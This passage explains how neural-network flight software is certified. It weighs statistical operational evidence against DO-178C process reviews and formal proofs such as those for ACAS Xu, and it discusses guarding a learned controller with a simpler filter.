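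This is a practical reason for the committee's level C limit. Operational evidence can be strong enough to support a system whose failure would be major but not, by itself, one whose failure would be catastrophic. The committee presents the limit as a precaution because the technology is new, and a later issue could change it.

Reviewing conventional code does not establish a failure probability of one in a billion. DO-178C, the standard for conventional aircraft software, requires reviews, traceable requirements and thorough tests, but assigns no failure rate to the finished software. Regulators accept this process because experts can inspect the logic and the resulting software has a long service record. Supporters of statistical evidence can fairly object that critics demand a number for neural networks that nobody has for conventional code. But a reviewer can see that a conventional program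 has no branch for a wet runway, while the same omission in a network's training may leave no visible sign.

A mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, which testing cannot do, but it establishes only the property that was chosen. For the ACAS Xu networks, proofs about single outputs did not rule out collisions in the closed loop. For networks that process camera images, even stating the property is difficult, because no exact formula defines which images contain a runway.

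One possible compromise is to protect a learned controller with a simpler filter, as in the planned formation flight. Reviewers could then apply the strictest methods to the filter and accept statistical evidence for the controller's neural network. But if the filter relied on a second neural network to estimate the lead aircraft's position from camera images, the safety case would still depend on that second network's measured accuracy.
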